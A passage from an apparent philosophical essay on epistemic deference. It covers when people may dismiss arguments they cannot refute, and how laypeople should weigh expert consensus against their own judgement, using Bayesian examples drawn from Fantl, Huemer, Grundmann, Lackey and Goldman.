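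Suppose there is a 1% chance that the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten, and that otherwise it is fair. One head has a likelihood ratio of 90/50, or 1.8, and raises the probability of a weighted coin from 1% to just under 2%. Ten heads in a row have a ratio of about 357 and raise it from 1% to 78%.

An argument that seems flawless is like a run of heads. It is strong evidence only if an argument for a false conclusion would rarely have seemed so good. Fantl uses Bayes' rule, where *M* means that the argument is misleading and *F* means that it seems flawless to the person judging it:

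P(*M* given *F*) = P(*F* given *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*F*)

If misleading arguments seem flawless to someone as often as arguments in general do, the first and last terms cancel, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The table shows the formula's results for an amateur and an expert who both start out 95% sure, using invented figures for their skill.

| | Chance that an argument for a falsehood seems flawless | Chance that an argument for a truth seems flawless | Probability that the argument is misleading, once it has seemed flawless |
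|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 60% | 70% | 94% |
| Expert | 5% | 90% | 51% |

The amateur can say that the argument would have looked good either way. The expert can't, because experts find far fewer misleading arguments flawless. For the same reason, Fantl does not conclude that amateurs judge better overall. The amateur's reasoning also makes them resist true conclusions just as strongly as false ones. If this argument was one of the few with a true conclusion, the amateur would remain 94% sure of something false.

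The calculation does not quite support Fantl's rule. The amateur's confidence should drop from 95% to 94%, but someone who follows the rule would be unwilling to lower their confidence at all.

Fantl argues that amateurism need not undermine the amateur's original belief, because that belief may rest on a different kind of evidence, which the amateur can judge. Suppose a layperson believes in human-caused warming because climate scientists agree about it, and then reads a contrarian's statistical analysis. The layperson may be unable to judge the statistics but able to judge whether to trust scientists. If the belief rested instead on the layperson's own attempt to analyse temperature records, it would deserve the same distrust as the contrarian's analysis. Fantl's position is close to Alexander's when the layperson relies on experts, as in the first case.

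Fantl uses an example from Todd Dilling to show where the protection stops. A surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. While waiting for a second opinion from your employer's doctor, you see your X-ray on the desk with the note "No visible fracture". You know nothing about X-rays, but you should still become less sure that the bone is broken. Fantl explains that such an X-ray is surprising if you have a fracture, whereas nobody should be surprised to meet a persuasive argument on a controversial question. If you had expected your employer's doctor to produce something persuasive whatever the truth was, the X-ray should hardly change your confidence.

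Amateurism does not explain why people can dismiss a false proof that 1 = 0 without finding the flaw, as Fantl admits. Most people are familiar with elementary algebra, and even a great mathematician who could not fault a new proof would not need to doubt arithmetic. A better explanation is the overwhelming evidence that 1 and 0 are different. If the odds are a billion to one that they differ, an argument that favours their being equal by a likelihood ratio of 1,000 still leaves the odds at a million to one. Few people can claim such odds on a disputed question. Fantl claims to know that no all-powerful and perfectly good creator exists, but the ease of dismissing Zeno's arguments does little to justify dismissing arguments for such a creator.

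The amateurism argument also implies that people who want to convince outsiders need to teach them enough about the subject to recognise a bad argument, partly by presenting the most damaging objections to their own case. Otherwise, a reader who finds no flaw can reasonably think they missed it through inexperience.

Ballantyne objects that amateurs should not get to keep their confidence just because they never did the work of becoming experts. An expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, so the amateur should too. Fantl replies that the amateur can reason that the argument was bound to look good to someone who barely understands it, and that an expert could presumably say where it goes wrong. If the amateur learns that an expert has also failed to find a flaw, this new evidence may destroy the amateur's knowledge.

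This is a good reply when the amateur has some idea of what experts think. Someone who reads a denial that smoking causes cancer can assume that doctors would find the mistake, because doctors overwhelmingly agree that smoking causes cancer. An amateur who doesn't know what experts think has much less reason to assume that an expert could answer the argument. The amateur's ignorance explains why the argument is weak evidence, but much of the amateur's confidence that its conclusion is false still comes from experts.

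Fantl also thinks that people can know some things because they seem obvious. On this view, someone may know that there are no psychic powers, and still know it after reading a statistical review of experiments and finding no flaw in it. Ballantyne doubts that an amateur's sense of the obvious is reliable, because amateurs haven't trained it on a representative sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that people do not need to be moral philosophers to know that certain acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople have strong support for many other beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. But most people learned about the Earth's orbit from others, and recognizing horribly wrong acts is weak evidence that someone's sense of the obvious is reliable about telepathy experiments.

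### People who only think they know

The main difficulty with the rule is that people who wrongly think they know something will also apply it. Someone certain that global warming is a hoax will dismiss climate scientists' arguments as misleading.

Fantl replies that people can misapply any rule of the form "if this is so, do that". If a gun is empty, it is safe to pull the trigger, and this remains true even though someone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty may kill somebody. He says his book is not a complete guide to what to believe, because it offers little help in telling when you know something.

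But people who are unsure about a gun can open it and look. One of the main ways to find out whether you know something is to listen to the case against it and see whether your belief holds up. People who follow Fantl's rule are unwilling to let that test change their minds. Fantl accepts that someone with excellent but misleading evidence should ignore the argument that would have corrected them, a consequence he calls unfortunate but right.

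Suppose 100 people are each sure they know something, and 85 of them do. Under Fantl's principle, those 85 should disregard counterarguments, but the other 15 have no such permission. Since all 100 think they are among the 85, all of them will disregard counterarguments. This may still be better than everyone giving in to arguments they cannot answer, if most of those arguments are misleading and would have persuaded the 85. But that defence depends on how persuasive false arguments are, which is Alexander's concern, and it does not require anyone to know anything.

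Alexander's policy can apply to someone who gives a claim only a 40% chance of being true. Fantl's rule would not help that person, but it does cover people who are competent in the field. It is also easier to abuse than Alexander's policy, because it requires people to believe they are right, which most people in a dispute already do. A person who uses Alexander's policy honestly has to admit to being a poor judge of the subject.

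Fantl is right that a person's failure to answer an argument does not prove they should be less confident. A critic who objects to this failure still has to show that the person did not know what they claimed to know. In practice, though, the critic will usually need another argument to do so.

### Talking to the other person

Fantl thinks that people who have decided not to be persuaded by an argument are often wrong to discuss it with its supporters. If they admit that nothing will change their minds, they tend to put the other person on the defensive, and if they hide it, they are being deceptive.

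McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, largely accepts Fantl's view that people need not be open-minded about claims they know are false, but is more hopeful than he is about conversation. She imagines a friend who loses their job, spends months at home on social media, and starts repeating QAnon conspiracy claims. She would try to understand what drew the friend to these ideas rather than present facts. She compares this to talking with someone whose anger is misplaced, where not saying everything you think can be kinder and need not be deceitful.

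Fantl agrees that some people can do this, but thinks it takes unusual charm. The friend believes they have found an amazing truth and wants to discuss it point by point. They would behave differently if they knew that the other person had no intention of learning from them, and Fantl compares hiding this to an estate agent concealing that the sellers of a house are avowed Nazis. Being honest is hardest for someone who can't find the flaw, because they have to admit both that they won't change their mind and that they can't say why the friend is wrong.

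### When arguments are rationalisations

People who offer arguments may also hide what motivates them, sometimes from themselves. In "Distrusting Reason" (1999), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith gave this as a reason to be wary of skilled arguers. Someone good at constructing arguments can use that skill to rationalise, finding reasons for a belief they hold on other grounds. Gascón (2020), in *Putting Reasons in their Place*, describes how Kornblith uses psychological research to criticise the idea that a belief is justified by the reasons a person can give for it. Gascón's own view is that reasons do not cause our beliefs and are mainly useful for arguing with others.

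Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) explain why rationalisation misleads listeners. If a person as capable as you finds a reason convincing, that is some evidence that you should too. But suppose a man opposes a tax because he would have to pay it, and then thinks of a clever economic argument against it. The argument did not convince him, since he already held the view. If you refuted it, he would probably look for another.

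A skilled rationaliser resembles Yudkowsky's clever arguer, except that nobody has hired him and he may believe he is giving his real reasons, so his honesty is little reason to trust his argument.

Fantl's reason for distrust requires listeners to know that the conclusion is false, and Alexander's requires them to be bad at judging the subject. Kornblith's requires neither. It also applies to listeners' own reasoning, so Huemer can use it in his case for deferring to experts. A clever person may be especially good at arguing that they already know the answer, and under Fantl's rule they should then stop listening.

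Distrust of this kind has limits, because a rationalisation can still be a sound argument. Fantl suspects people should sometimes discount an argument because its supporters are biased, but he says he has no decisive argument for this. An author's motives don't matter for a proof that readers can check line by line, but they do matter when readers have to take the evidence on trust, as Velikovsky's readers did.

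## Deferring to experts instead of judging for oneself

Alexander gets his view of the Bronze Age from archaeology professors, and the layperson in Fantl's example gets a belief in global warming from climate scientists. If experts supply the belief anyway, people could go to them first and skip the arguments. Huemer recommends this in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He wrote it for fellow philosophers, who regularly urge students to think through difficult issues for themselves.

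Huemer imagines a friend with chronic abdominal pains. Hardly anyone would advise this friend to ignore the doctors, make a diagnosis alone and choose a treatment. Huemer asks why advice to ignore the experts should be any better on gun control or evolution, and suggests there may be no relevant difference.

### Three strategies compared

The argument concerns an ordinary person interested in a public controversy, who would most like to have a true belief about it but would rather have no belief than a false one. If they follow Credulity, they look for a poll of the experts, or check the conclusions of several books and articles if they can't find one, and adopt the majority view. If they follow Skepticism, they suspend judgement at once, which takes no work. If they follow Critical Thinking, they assess the experts' reasons but don't give them extra weight because experts find them convincing.

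Huemer describes three possible outcomes of thinking for oneself when the experts agree. The person may reach the experts' conclusion, but they are no more likely to be right than if they had adopted it without thinking it through. They may reach a different conclusion, which is probably a mistake, since the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. Or they may stay undecided, and have probably passed up a true belief.

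When the experts disagree, as they do about gun control, Huemer recommends Skepticism. Someone who investigates anyway may end up undecided, which they could have been without doing the work. If they do form a belief, they should distrust it, because they probably can't settle a question that the experts have failed to settle.

His measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, stand for the experts and the person's own judgement, and he assumes that the person can use only one. The better device has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and the worse one has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If the person can use both devices, their errors are independent, and they disagree, the odds that the better one is right are 4 to 1.5, or about 73%. The worse device can therefore lower the person's confidence, but it can't change which answer is more probable.

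### Eleven experts and one layperson

The case for deference is stronger with a group of experts. Suppose 11 of them answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The majority is right whenever six or more of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* experts are right. The majority's view has a likelihood ratio of 92 to 8, or about 12. A layperson who is right 60% of the time and disagrees should still give the majority about an 89% chance of being right. If the layperson agrees, that chance rises to about 95%.

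This layperson should side with the majority of experts even if the vote is six to five. Each expert's vote has a ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so the majority's one extra vote outweighs the layperson's own judgment, which has a ratio of 1.5.

Experts are rarely independent, though, because they share teachers, data and assumptions. Suppose each of the 11 experts is still right 70% of the time, but on some questions they all repeat a single source, which is also right 70% of the time.

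| How often all the experts repeat one source | Chance that the majority is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% | 12 |
| On a quarter of questions | 87% | 6.5 |
| On half of questions | 81% | 4.3 |
| Always | 70% | 2.3 |

Adding more experts does little to fix this. If they all repeat one source on half of all questions, even a thousand of them would be right at most 85% of the time. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip cites Alvin Goldman's point that someone who merely repeats another person's opinion adds no evidence. He also cites Jennifer Lackey's reply that experts check one another's work at least a little, so a second expert normally adds some evidence.

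A very strong consensus can be a sign of shared errors. If eleven independent experts were each right 70% of the time, they would all agree on the right answer only about 2% of the time. When nearly everyone in a field agrees, either its members are much more accurate than these experts or their judgments aren't independent, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

But even in the last row of the table, the experts' view is worth more than the layperson's 1.5. Shared errors are a reason to be less confident in a consensus, but they are a reason to prefer one's own judgement only if they make the experts less accurate than oneself.

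Huemer writes that the strength of consensus a person should require depends on how much they mind being wrong. Someone who thinks a false belief is five times as bad as a true one is good should believe an answer only if the odds in its favour are better than 5 to 1. Going by the table's last column, they should adopt the majority view in the first two rows and suspend judgement in the last two.

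The same model supports Huemer's advice about divided experts, provided there are enough experts. Eleven independent experts would split six to five about 19% of the time even if each were 70% reliable, so a close vote in a small group is weak evidence about their ability. A hundred such experts would split 55 to 45 or closer only about once in a thousand times. An even division across a large field is therefore strong evidence that its members are not reliable on that question.

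### The student's conclusion

Huemer also presents a puzzle for professors who teach critical thinking. Suppose a student tells you that, after thorough study, he has concluded that ethical non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that moral statements do not describe facts) is correct. You know that he is sincere, has passed a critical thinking course and has done his best. You have not had time to study the question yourself. Should you now believe in non-cognitivism?

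Few professors would accept a conclusion just because a normal student had reached it by thinking carefully. But if the student's careful thinking is too unreliable for a professor to accept its result, it is hard to see why the student should accept it. In the model, if the student is right 60% of the time on such questions, his conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for both of them.

Huemer argues that the student should doubt his conclusion as much as you do, even if he can see how good his reasons are and you have only heard the conclusion. You doubt it because many people have studied the question just as carefully and disagreed with him, and you could tell him so. This argument is convincing for a subject like non-cognitivism, where careful people reach many different answers. It is weaker when the student has found something easy to check, such as an arithmetical mistake in a published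 table.

### Huemer's replies to objections

Huemer thinks ordinary people would not benefit from weighing their own assessment of the arguments alongside expert opinion, because they are tempted to give their own impressions too much weight and the most they could gain is very small. He accepts that an ideal reasoner would generally benefit from the extra information.

In the example of the 11 experts, a layperson who is right 60% of the time but thinks the figure is 95% would put their own odds of being right at 19 to 1, and would overrule the majority at every disagreement. They would then be right 60% of the time, instead of the 92% they could reach by deferring. Overruling independent experts in this way takes extreme overconfidence, but if the experts always repeat one source, anyone who thinks they are right more than 70% of the time will do it.

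Another objection is that without training in critical thinking there would be no new philosophers. Huemer answers that very few students become philosophers, and that the profession has plenty of applicants. In any case, a benefit to future scholarship would not show that a student's present belief is rational. However, deference does depend on some people judging for themselves. If 10 of the 11 experts deferred to the eleventh, the majority would be right 70% of the time, no more often than the eleventh expert alone, and nobody could tell from the vote that the others had deferred.

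People may also want more from their beliefs than truth. Huemer considers reasonableness and knowledge, and thinks deference provides both at least as well as Critical Thinking. If the experts are reliable, a true belief based on their word can count as knowledge, and if they are not, the layperson probably isn't reliable either. He does not discuss understanding, which is the better example for his critics because a person can know on a mathematician's word that a theorem is true without understanding why.

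The last objection is that Huemer's thesis undermines itself. Most experts on reasoning favour Critical Thinking, so a layperson who followed Credulity would have to reject Credulity. Huemer replies that he is addressing the experts. They have to judge his argument on its merits, and if it convinces them, laypeople can accept it on their authority.

This reply is consistent, but it means that lay readers should not yet accept Huemer's view, even if his argument convinces them. Worsnip writes that it is controversial whether laypeople should set aside their own judgement entirely, and lists philosophers on both sides. Huemer's rule therefore implies that laypeople should suspend judgement about how much to defer.

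### When to trust one's own judgement

Huemer allows some exceptions. A decision in someone's personal life has no published experts, so Credulity is unavailable and the person may have to think it through. Critical Thinking may also be the best choice when experts are less able than ordinary people to assess the arguments, or have not generally tried to assess them. He has in mind a question that an honest effort would settle fairly easily, but that many experts have not made that effort to answer because they are biased. He cites Kornblith's argument that intelligence can make bias worse.

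Experts can be biased or make careless mistakes, but so can laypeople, so a layperson needs evidence that the experts are worse in this respect before refusing to defer to them. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a consensus could reject it by accusing the people behind it of bias. Even with this requirement, the layperson has to judge whether the evidence of bias is good, and people who reject vaccines often think they have plenty of good evidence.

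Experts may also be answering a different question from the layperson's. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist, who is an expert on how a virus spreads but not on how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education. A layperson can defer to the epidemiologist about the spread of the virus and still have to decide how to balance those concerns.

### Replacing one's own reasons

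Huemer advises people to leave their own assessment out because they would probably misuse it. Some philosophers hold a stronger view, called preemption, that an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons on the question instead of being added to them. According to the total evidence view, a person should weigh the authority's judgement together with all their other evidence, even if that judgement usually outweighs the rest.

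In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) summarises her case for preemption, which she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. The other reasons still exist, but they no longer bear on the decision. Zagzebski thinks beliefs can work the same way. A person is justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give them the truth than working it out themselves. They are also justified if they conscientiously judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own careful reflection.

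Raz's main argument is that if you are wrong more often than an authority, you can only match its record by following it every time. Suppose you instead give its opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it. You will make mistakes as rarely as the authority does in the cases where you end up agreeing with it, but he says you will make them at your own higher rate in the cases where you overrule it.

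Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75% of trials, which makes them right 62.5% of the time.

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the total evidence view, on which people weigh an expert's opinion together with their other reasons. She thinks experts should act like expert witnesses in court, who advise the jurors without replacing them. She points out that someone could always follow an authority because its opinion outweighs their other reasons, without discarding those reasons. She also thinks people could be right more often than the authority by following it except when its claim is highly doubtful.

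Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, replies that the weight a layperson gives an expert has to match how trustworthy the expert is, so it can't simply be set high enough for the expert's view to prevail. In his example, an expert gives a claim a 55% chance of being true, a layperson gives it 10%, and the layperson considers the expert twice as trustworthy. The weighted average is 40%, so the layperson disbelieves a claim that the expert weakly believes. This shows that weighing and deferring can lead to different answers, but not that deferring leads to the better one. An expert at 55% is almost undecided, and even a little evidence the expert lacked could justify disbelieving the claim.

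Raz's argument has a similar gap. He assumes that people are no more accurate than usual when they overrule an authority, whereas Lackey wants them to do so only when they have unusually good grounds. Suppose an authority is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 10 of its answers seem absurd to you. Rejecting all 10 raises your score from 80 to 82 if six of them are wrong, but lowers it to 76 if only three are. Lackey's rule makes you more accurate if more than half of the expert claims that seem absurd to you are false.

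Grundmann doubts that they are. He cites research by the psychologist David Dunning, which suggests that people with little competence in a field are often confident for bad reasons, such as that an answer comes to mind easily or fits what they already believe. One of his examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch. About 85% of people refuse, thinking the chances are equal, although switching wins two times in three. The puzzle shows that laypeople can be confidently wrong when experts are right, but Grundmann chose it for that purpose. He acknowledges that whether Lackey's rule would improve people's records is an empirical question.

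### Grundmann's argument from defeated reasons

Grundmann's second argument for preemption does not depend on track records. On this argument, a layperson who hears from an expert is in much the same position as Aisha, the pilot who learns that she may have hypoxia. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater because it makes a person's reasons unusable without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, once you learn that a red lamp is shining on some objects, their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are red, however vivid the color is.

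In Grundmann's example, someone asks for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, and Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, answers 198,451 within seconds. Grundmann argues that you then have no rational use for your own reasoning. If you work out the sum and get the same number, your calculation makes no difference, and if you get another number, you have probably made a mistake.

But agreement does make a difference. Two people who add up large numbers separately will rarely make mistakes that lead to the same wrong total, so if you get 198,451 too, Bryan is almost certainly right. Your calculation has raised your confidence in his answer even though you are much worse at arithmetic than he is. Grundmann could say that the gain is too small to matter, but then his conclusion would be the same as Huemer's practical advice.

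Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* argues that an expert has most probably considered all the evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice. Any resulting shift away from the expert's degree of confidence is probably a mistake. This is a good reason not to count the same study once when the expert cites it and again when you read it. The argument applies less well to an independent check on the expert's reasoning, which can catch a mistake even when both people have the same evidence.

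Preemption in this version applies only if the layperson has no reason to think that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that more than one answer would be rational. In *Epistemic Authority*, Christoph Jäger (2022) also requires a minimum gap in reliability between the two people. Someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

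Grundmann also has laypeople set aside only those of their own reasons that fall within the expert's field. They can still notice a contradiction, use knowledge from another discipline, or find out what other experts think. The biologist Peter Duesberg denied that a virus causes AIDS, and laypeople could reject his view despite his impressive credentials because his colleagues had examined and rejected it. A patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life can reason that they would have heard of such a treatment if other doctors used it.

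But Grundmann admits that in an isolated community with one doctor and no access to other medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the prescription. He says much the same of a community whose only moral authority is a pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Lackey considers this a decisive objection, because the members have overwhelming evidence from their own lives that the pastor is wrong. Grundmann answers that rational beliefs can be false, and that people in such places are unlikely to correct these beliefs through their own reasoning. That may be true of most of them, but it is a poor reason to call a member who does so irrational.

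Another of his concessions is hard to reconcile with preemption. He says that if 1,000 laypeople independently do a calculation and all get the same answer, their agreement can outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time, even if each layperson is only slightly better than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, agreement among 55 would be enough. It is difficult to see why a layperson among those 55 should count the other 54 answers as evidence but not their own.

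Grundmann (2026) develops the theory in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, and answers ten common objections. He still holds that expert testimony can make a layperson's own critical reasoning unusable for forming a belief, but he also wants laypeople to be able to scrutinise experts. In another paper, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. This fits the calculations above, where a layperson's opinion counts for almost nothing against 11 independent experts and rather more against a single expert who is nearly undecided.

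People who defer to experts can still learn to reason. Grundmann describes an amateur mathematician who believes theorems on an expert's word but tries to prove them anyway, without basing any belief on the attempts. The attempts give the amateur understanding, and comparing them with the expert's answers shows whether the amateur is improving. For much the same reason, Alexander suggested practising on questions where experts agree.

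### Where deference and refusal part

Someone who defers starts from what the experts think, rather than from their own existing beliefs as Alexander's policy recommends. A person brought up on astrology would probably give it up if they deferred to experts but keep it if they followed Alexander's policy. The two policies differ most when the experts are divided.

Suppose only one in ten new drugs for a disease has turned out to work, and doctors are evenly split about the latest one. If such a split is as likely when a drug works as when it fails, the split has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the drug still has a 10% chance of working. Alexander's policy gives the right answer here. Suspending judgement, as Huemer recommends, would be a mistake if it meant ignoring the fact that most such drugs fail.

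But suppose a patient is 90% sure that the drug works because they read the trial report and found it persuasive. The doctors read it too, and half of them disagree, so the patient should trust their own reading much less. Under Alexander's policy, the patient could ignore every argument against the drug and stay at 90%. Keeping a prior when experts disagree is therefore sensible if the prior rests on something like a known success rate, but much less sensible if it rests on the person's own attempt to answer the question they disagree about. Most people's opinions about gun control, or about how dangerous advanced AI will be, are closer to the patient's.

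The policies also differ when experts change their minds. Most geologists rejected the idea that continents move until the 1960s, then accepted it within a few years. Under Alexander's policy, someone who had learned the older view at school and read a persuasive book about moving continents in 1970 could have dismissed the book and kept believing a view that geologists had abandoned. Someone who deferred to geologists would have had to find out what they now thought. Alexander himself relies on archaeologists, so he avoids this problem as long as he checks what they think from time to time.

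A reversal is also evidence that the field's settled views can be wrong, which should make people somewhat less confident in its new view. It doesn't follow that they should have relied on their own judgement before the experts changed their minds. A layperson following either policy in 1950 would have been wrong about whether the continents move, and would have done better to believe a good argument that they do. But Velikovsky published his first bestseller the same year, and the layperson would have found his arguments convincing too.

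## The case for judging arguments for oneself

A person who defers to experts still has to judge who the experts are. This is easy in geology, where universities list the geologists and nearly all of them agree about continental drift. It is harder when two people with impressive titles contradict each other on television, and anyone who sides with one of them is relying on their own judgment. Critics of deference ask why people who aren't trusted to judge arguments should be trusted to choose between experts.

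Worsnip points out that "expert" can mean either someone with recognised status, such as a professor, or someone who is actually reliable. Status is easy to check, but people who have it are sometimes misinformed, biased or lying. Reliable people deserve deference, but finding out whether someone has usually been right seems to require knowing the right answers already. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think they are unreliable. People who follow this advice still have to judge for themselves whether such reasons are strong.

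### Signs a novice can use

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't assess most of the evidence, but can look at how each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) reviewed the same five signs and concluded they help much less than Goldman hoped.

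A novice who can't tell whether an expert's claims are true may still notice that the expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the expert knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are also good at debating. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky supports Levy's view, since each new reply seemed to defeat the one before. Leaving an objection unanswered also doesn't necessarily show ignorance, because historians rarely bother to answer pseudohistorians.

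Counting the experts on each side works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second agrees. The second opinion multiplies the odds by:

P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

A follower who repeats 80% of what a guru says, whether true or false, adds no evidence, because the ratio of his endorsement rate for true claims to his rate for false ones is 80/80, or 1. A colleague who checks the guru's reasons, and endorses 90% of his true claims but only 45% of his false ones, has a ratio of 2. If the guru's word alone made a claim 80% likely, this colleague's agreement would raise it to 89%.

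Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Copying can carry information when people choose carefully whom to copy. If most of the nurses in a hospital would pick the same surgeon for their own operation, a patient learns something about the surgeon, even if the nurses then repeat whatever the surgeon says. Goldman's formula still holds for followers whose choice of leader provides no information.

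It is harder to find out how independent the experts are. Levy observes that scientists constantly have to rely on one another, so some dependence is healthy, and that it takes knowledge of the field to tell when there is too much. People who reject climate science often accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and a novice can't easily check whether they are right. But even if they are, that isn't enough to dismiss what the scientists say. As the calculations about shared sources showed, experts who all repeat one reliable source still provide as much evidence as that source does.

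Credentials rule out people who have never studied the subject, but they seldom settle a dispute that has lasted for years. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied with campaigners spreading doubt about established science.

Interests can be more revealing. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose half the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Company-funded studies would then have failed to reach one for at least 90% of the bad drugs, so a good drug would be at most 1.1 times as likely as a bad one to avoid an unfavourable conclusion. In the nonprofit-funded studies, it could be up to 4.2 times as likely. However, companies may have mainly funded studies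 of drugs they expected to do well, in which case their studies would be less biased than these figures suggest. Levy adds that academic scientists also need grants and prestige, so each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias.

Goldman puts most trust in track records, and he argues that people don't always need to be experts to check them. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see whether one occurs. Car owners can likewise see whether a repair worked. Once novices have used such checks to confirm that a few people are experts, they can give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

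Levy replies that even a mechanic's record is less informative than it looks. If your new brake pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed them. In public disputes, experts may not agree on what happened even afterwards. For example, researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Levy also notes that disputes in which anyone can easily read the record don't usually last, so records don't help in the disputes that remain.

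Levy concludes that people use Goldman's signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts an institution, whether a major university or a rival to it, will trust the people it appoints. He compares a novice who tries to do more than this to a physicist who makes confident pronouncements about epidemiology. His account fits the disputes he chose, but those disputes have persisted, which makes them the hardest cases. Anyone can check some forecasts without already trusting the forecaster, and a failed one can count against someone the novice has trusted for years.

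### Whether deference already involves critical thinking

Choosing experts takes skill, and two of Huemer's critics base their replies on this. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that a reasonable form of Credulity requires Critical Thinking, so if such Credulity is responsible, Critical Thinking must be too. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, makes a similar point. Unless there is a poll of experts, a person has to identify the relevant ones and work out what most of them think, which most teachers would call critical thinking.

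The reply succeeds as a defence of critical thinking courses. It is less successful against Huemer, who uses "Critical Thinking", capitalised, to mean assessing the arguments on the disputed question itself. A patient who checks that a surgeon has a licence is thinking critically about the surgeon, but not in Huemer's sense, because the patient is not attempting a diagnosis.

Even so, Huemer's comparison leaves out the chance of choosing the wrong experts. Suppose the real experts' majority view is right 92% of the time, a group of plausible cranks 30% of the time, and a layperson judging alone 60% of the time.

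| How often the layperson picks the real experts | How often deferring gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| Always | 92% |
| Three times in four | 77% |
| Half the time | 61% |
| One time in four | 46% |

Deferring is better than judging alone as long as the layperson picks the real experts at least about half the time. That is easy on most questions in medicine or geology. It may be hard for someone whose friends and newspapers all recommend the cranks, but such a person has probably heard mainly the cranks' arguments too, and may be right less than 60% of the time when judging alone.

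*Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility*, a 2013 conference paper, makes two other objections. The first is that Huemer misrepresents critical thinking as a refusal to rely on anyone's intellectual authority. Good critical thinkers do rely on authorities when they have reason to, so the objection is right about how the term is ordinarily used. But a critical thinker who accepts a view because experts hold it is doing what Huemer recommends.

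The other objection is that Huemer's idea of responsibility is too individualistic. He asks which strategy will give one person true beliefs, but people may also owe something to those who rely on them. This is a good reason to look beyond the individual, though it doesn't make the individual's own conclusions more accurate. Someone with a duty to investigate could do so and still believe the experts over their own conclusions when the two differ.

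### Questions of value

Vaidya's better argument is that public controversies differ from Huemer's medical example. A patient with abdominal pain wants it to stop, and can tell whether a treatment has worked. People who disagree about gun control disagree partly about facts, such as whether stricter laws reduce accidental deaths, and partly about how much liberty or self-defence matters. An expert on accidental gun deaths may have no special knowledge of the value of liberty.

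Vaidya doubts that we should assume moral experts exist. He thinks a moral expert's verdicts should at least not depend on the order in which the cases are presented, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order substantially affected philosophers' moral judgements, even those of ethics specialists. People cannot apply Huemer's rule to moral questions if there are no moral experts. If there are, they disagree about controversial questions, so ordinary people who followed the rule would have to suspend judgement about much of what they value.

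This limits the scope of Huemer's argument, as the example of the epidemiologist did. Worsnip notes that philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer on moral questions. Experts can also fail to separate facts from values. A reader commenting on Friedman's reply to Huemer recalled that doctors and biologists widely supported forced sterilisation in the early twentieth century, combining their knowledge with the values of their class. A citizen who accepted everything they said about heredity could still have rejected the policy. But Huemer's argument still holds for the factual part of each controversy.

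Vaidya also defends critical thinking for reasons unrelated to reliability. Each person has what he calls a critical identity, a set of values and methods they use to evaluate claims. Someone evaluating a flat tax might ask whether the argument for it is valid, or how the tax would affect people of different classes. He thinks a democracy should seek its citizens' assent, which requires them to understand an argument, think its premises support its conclusion, and believe the conclusion for that reason.

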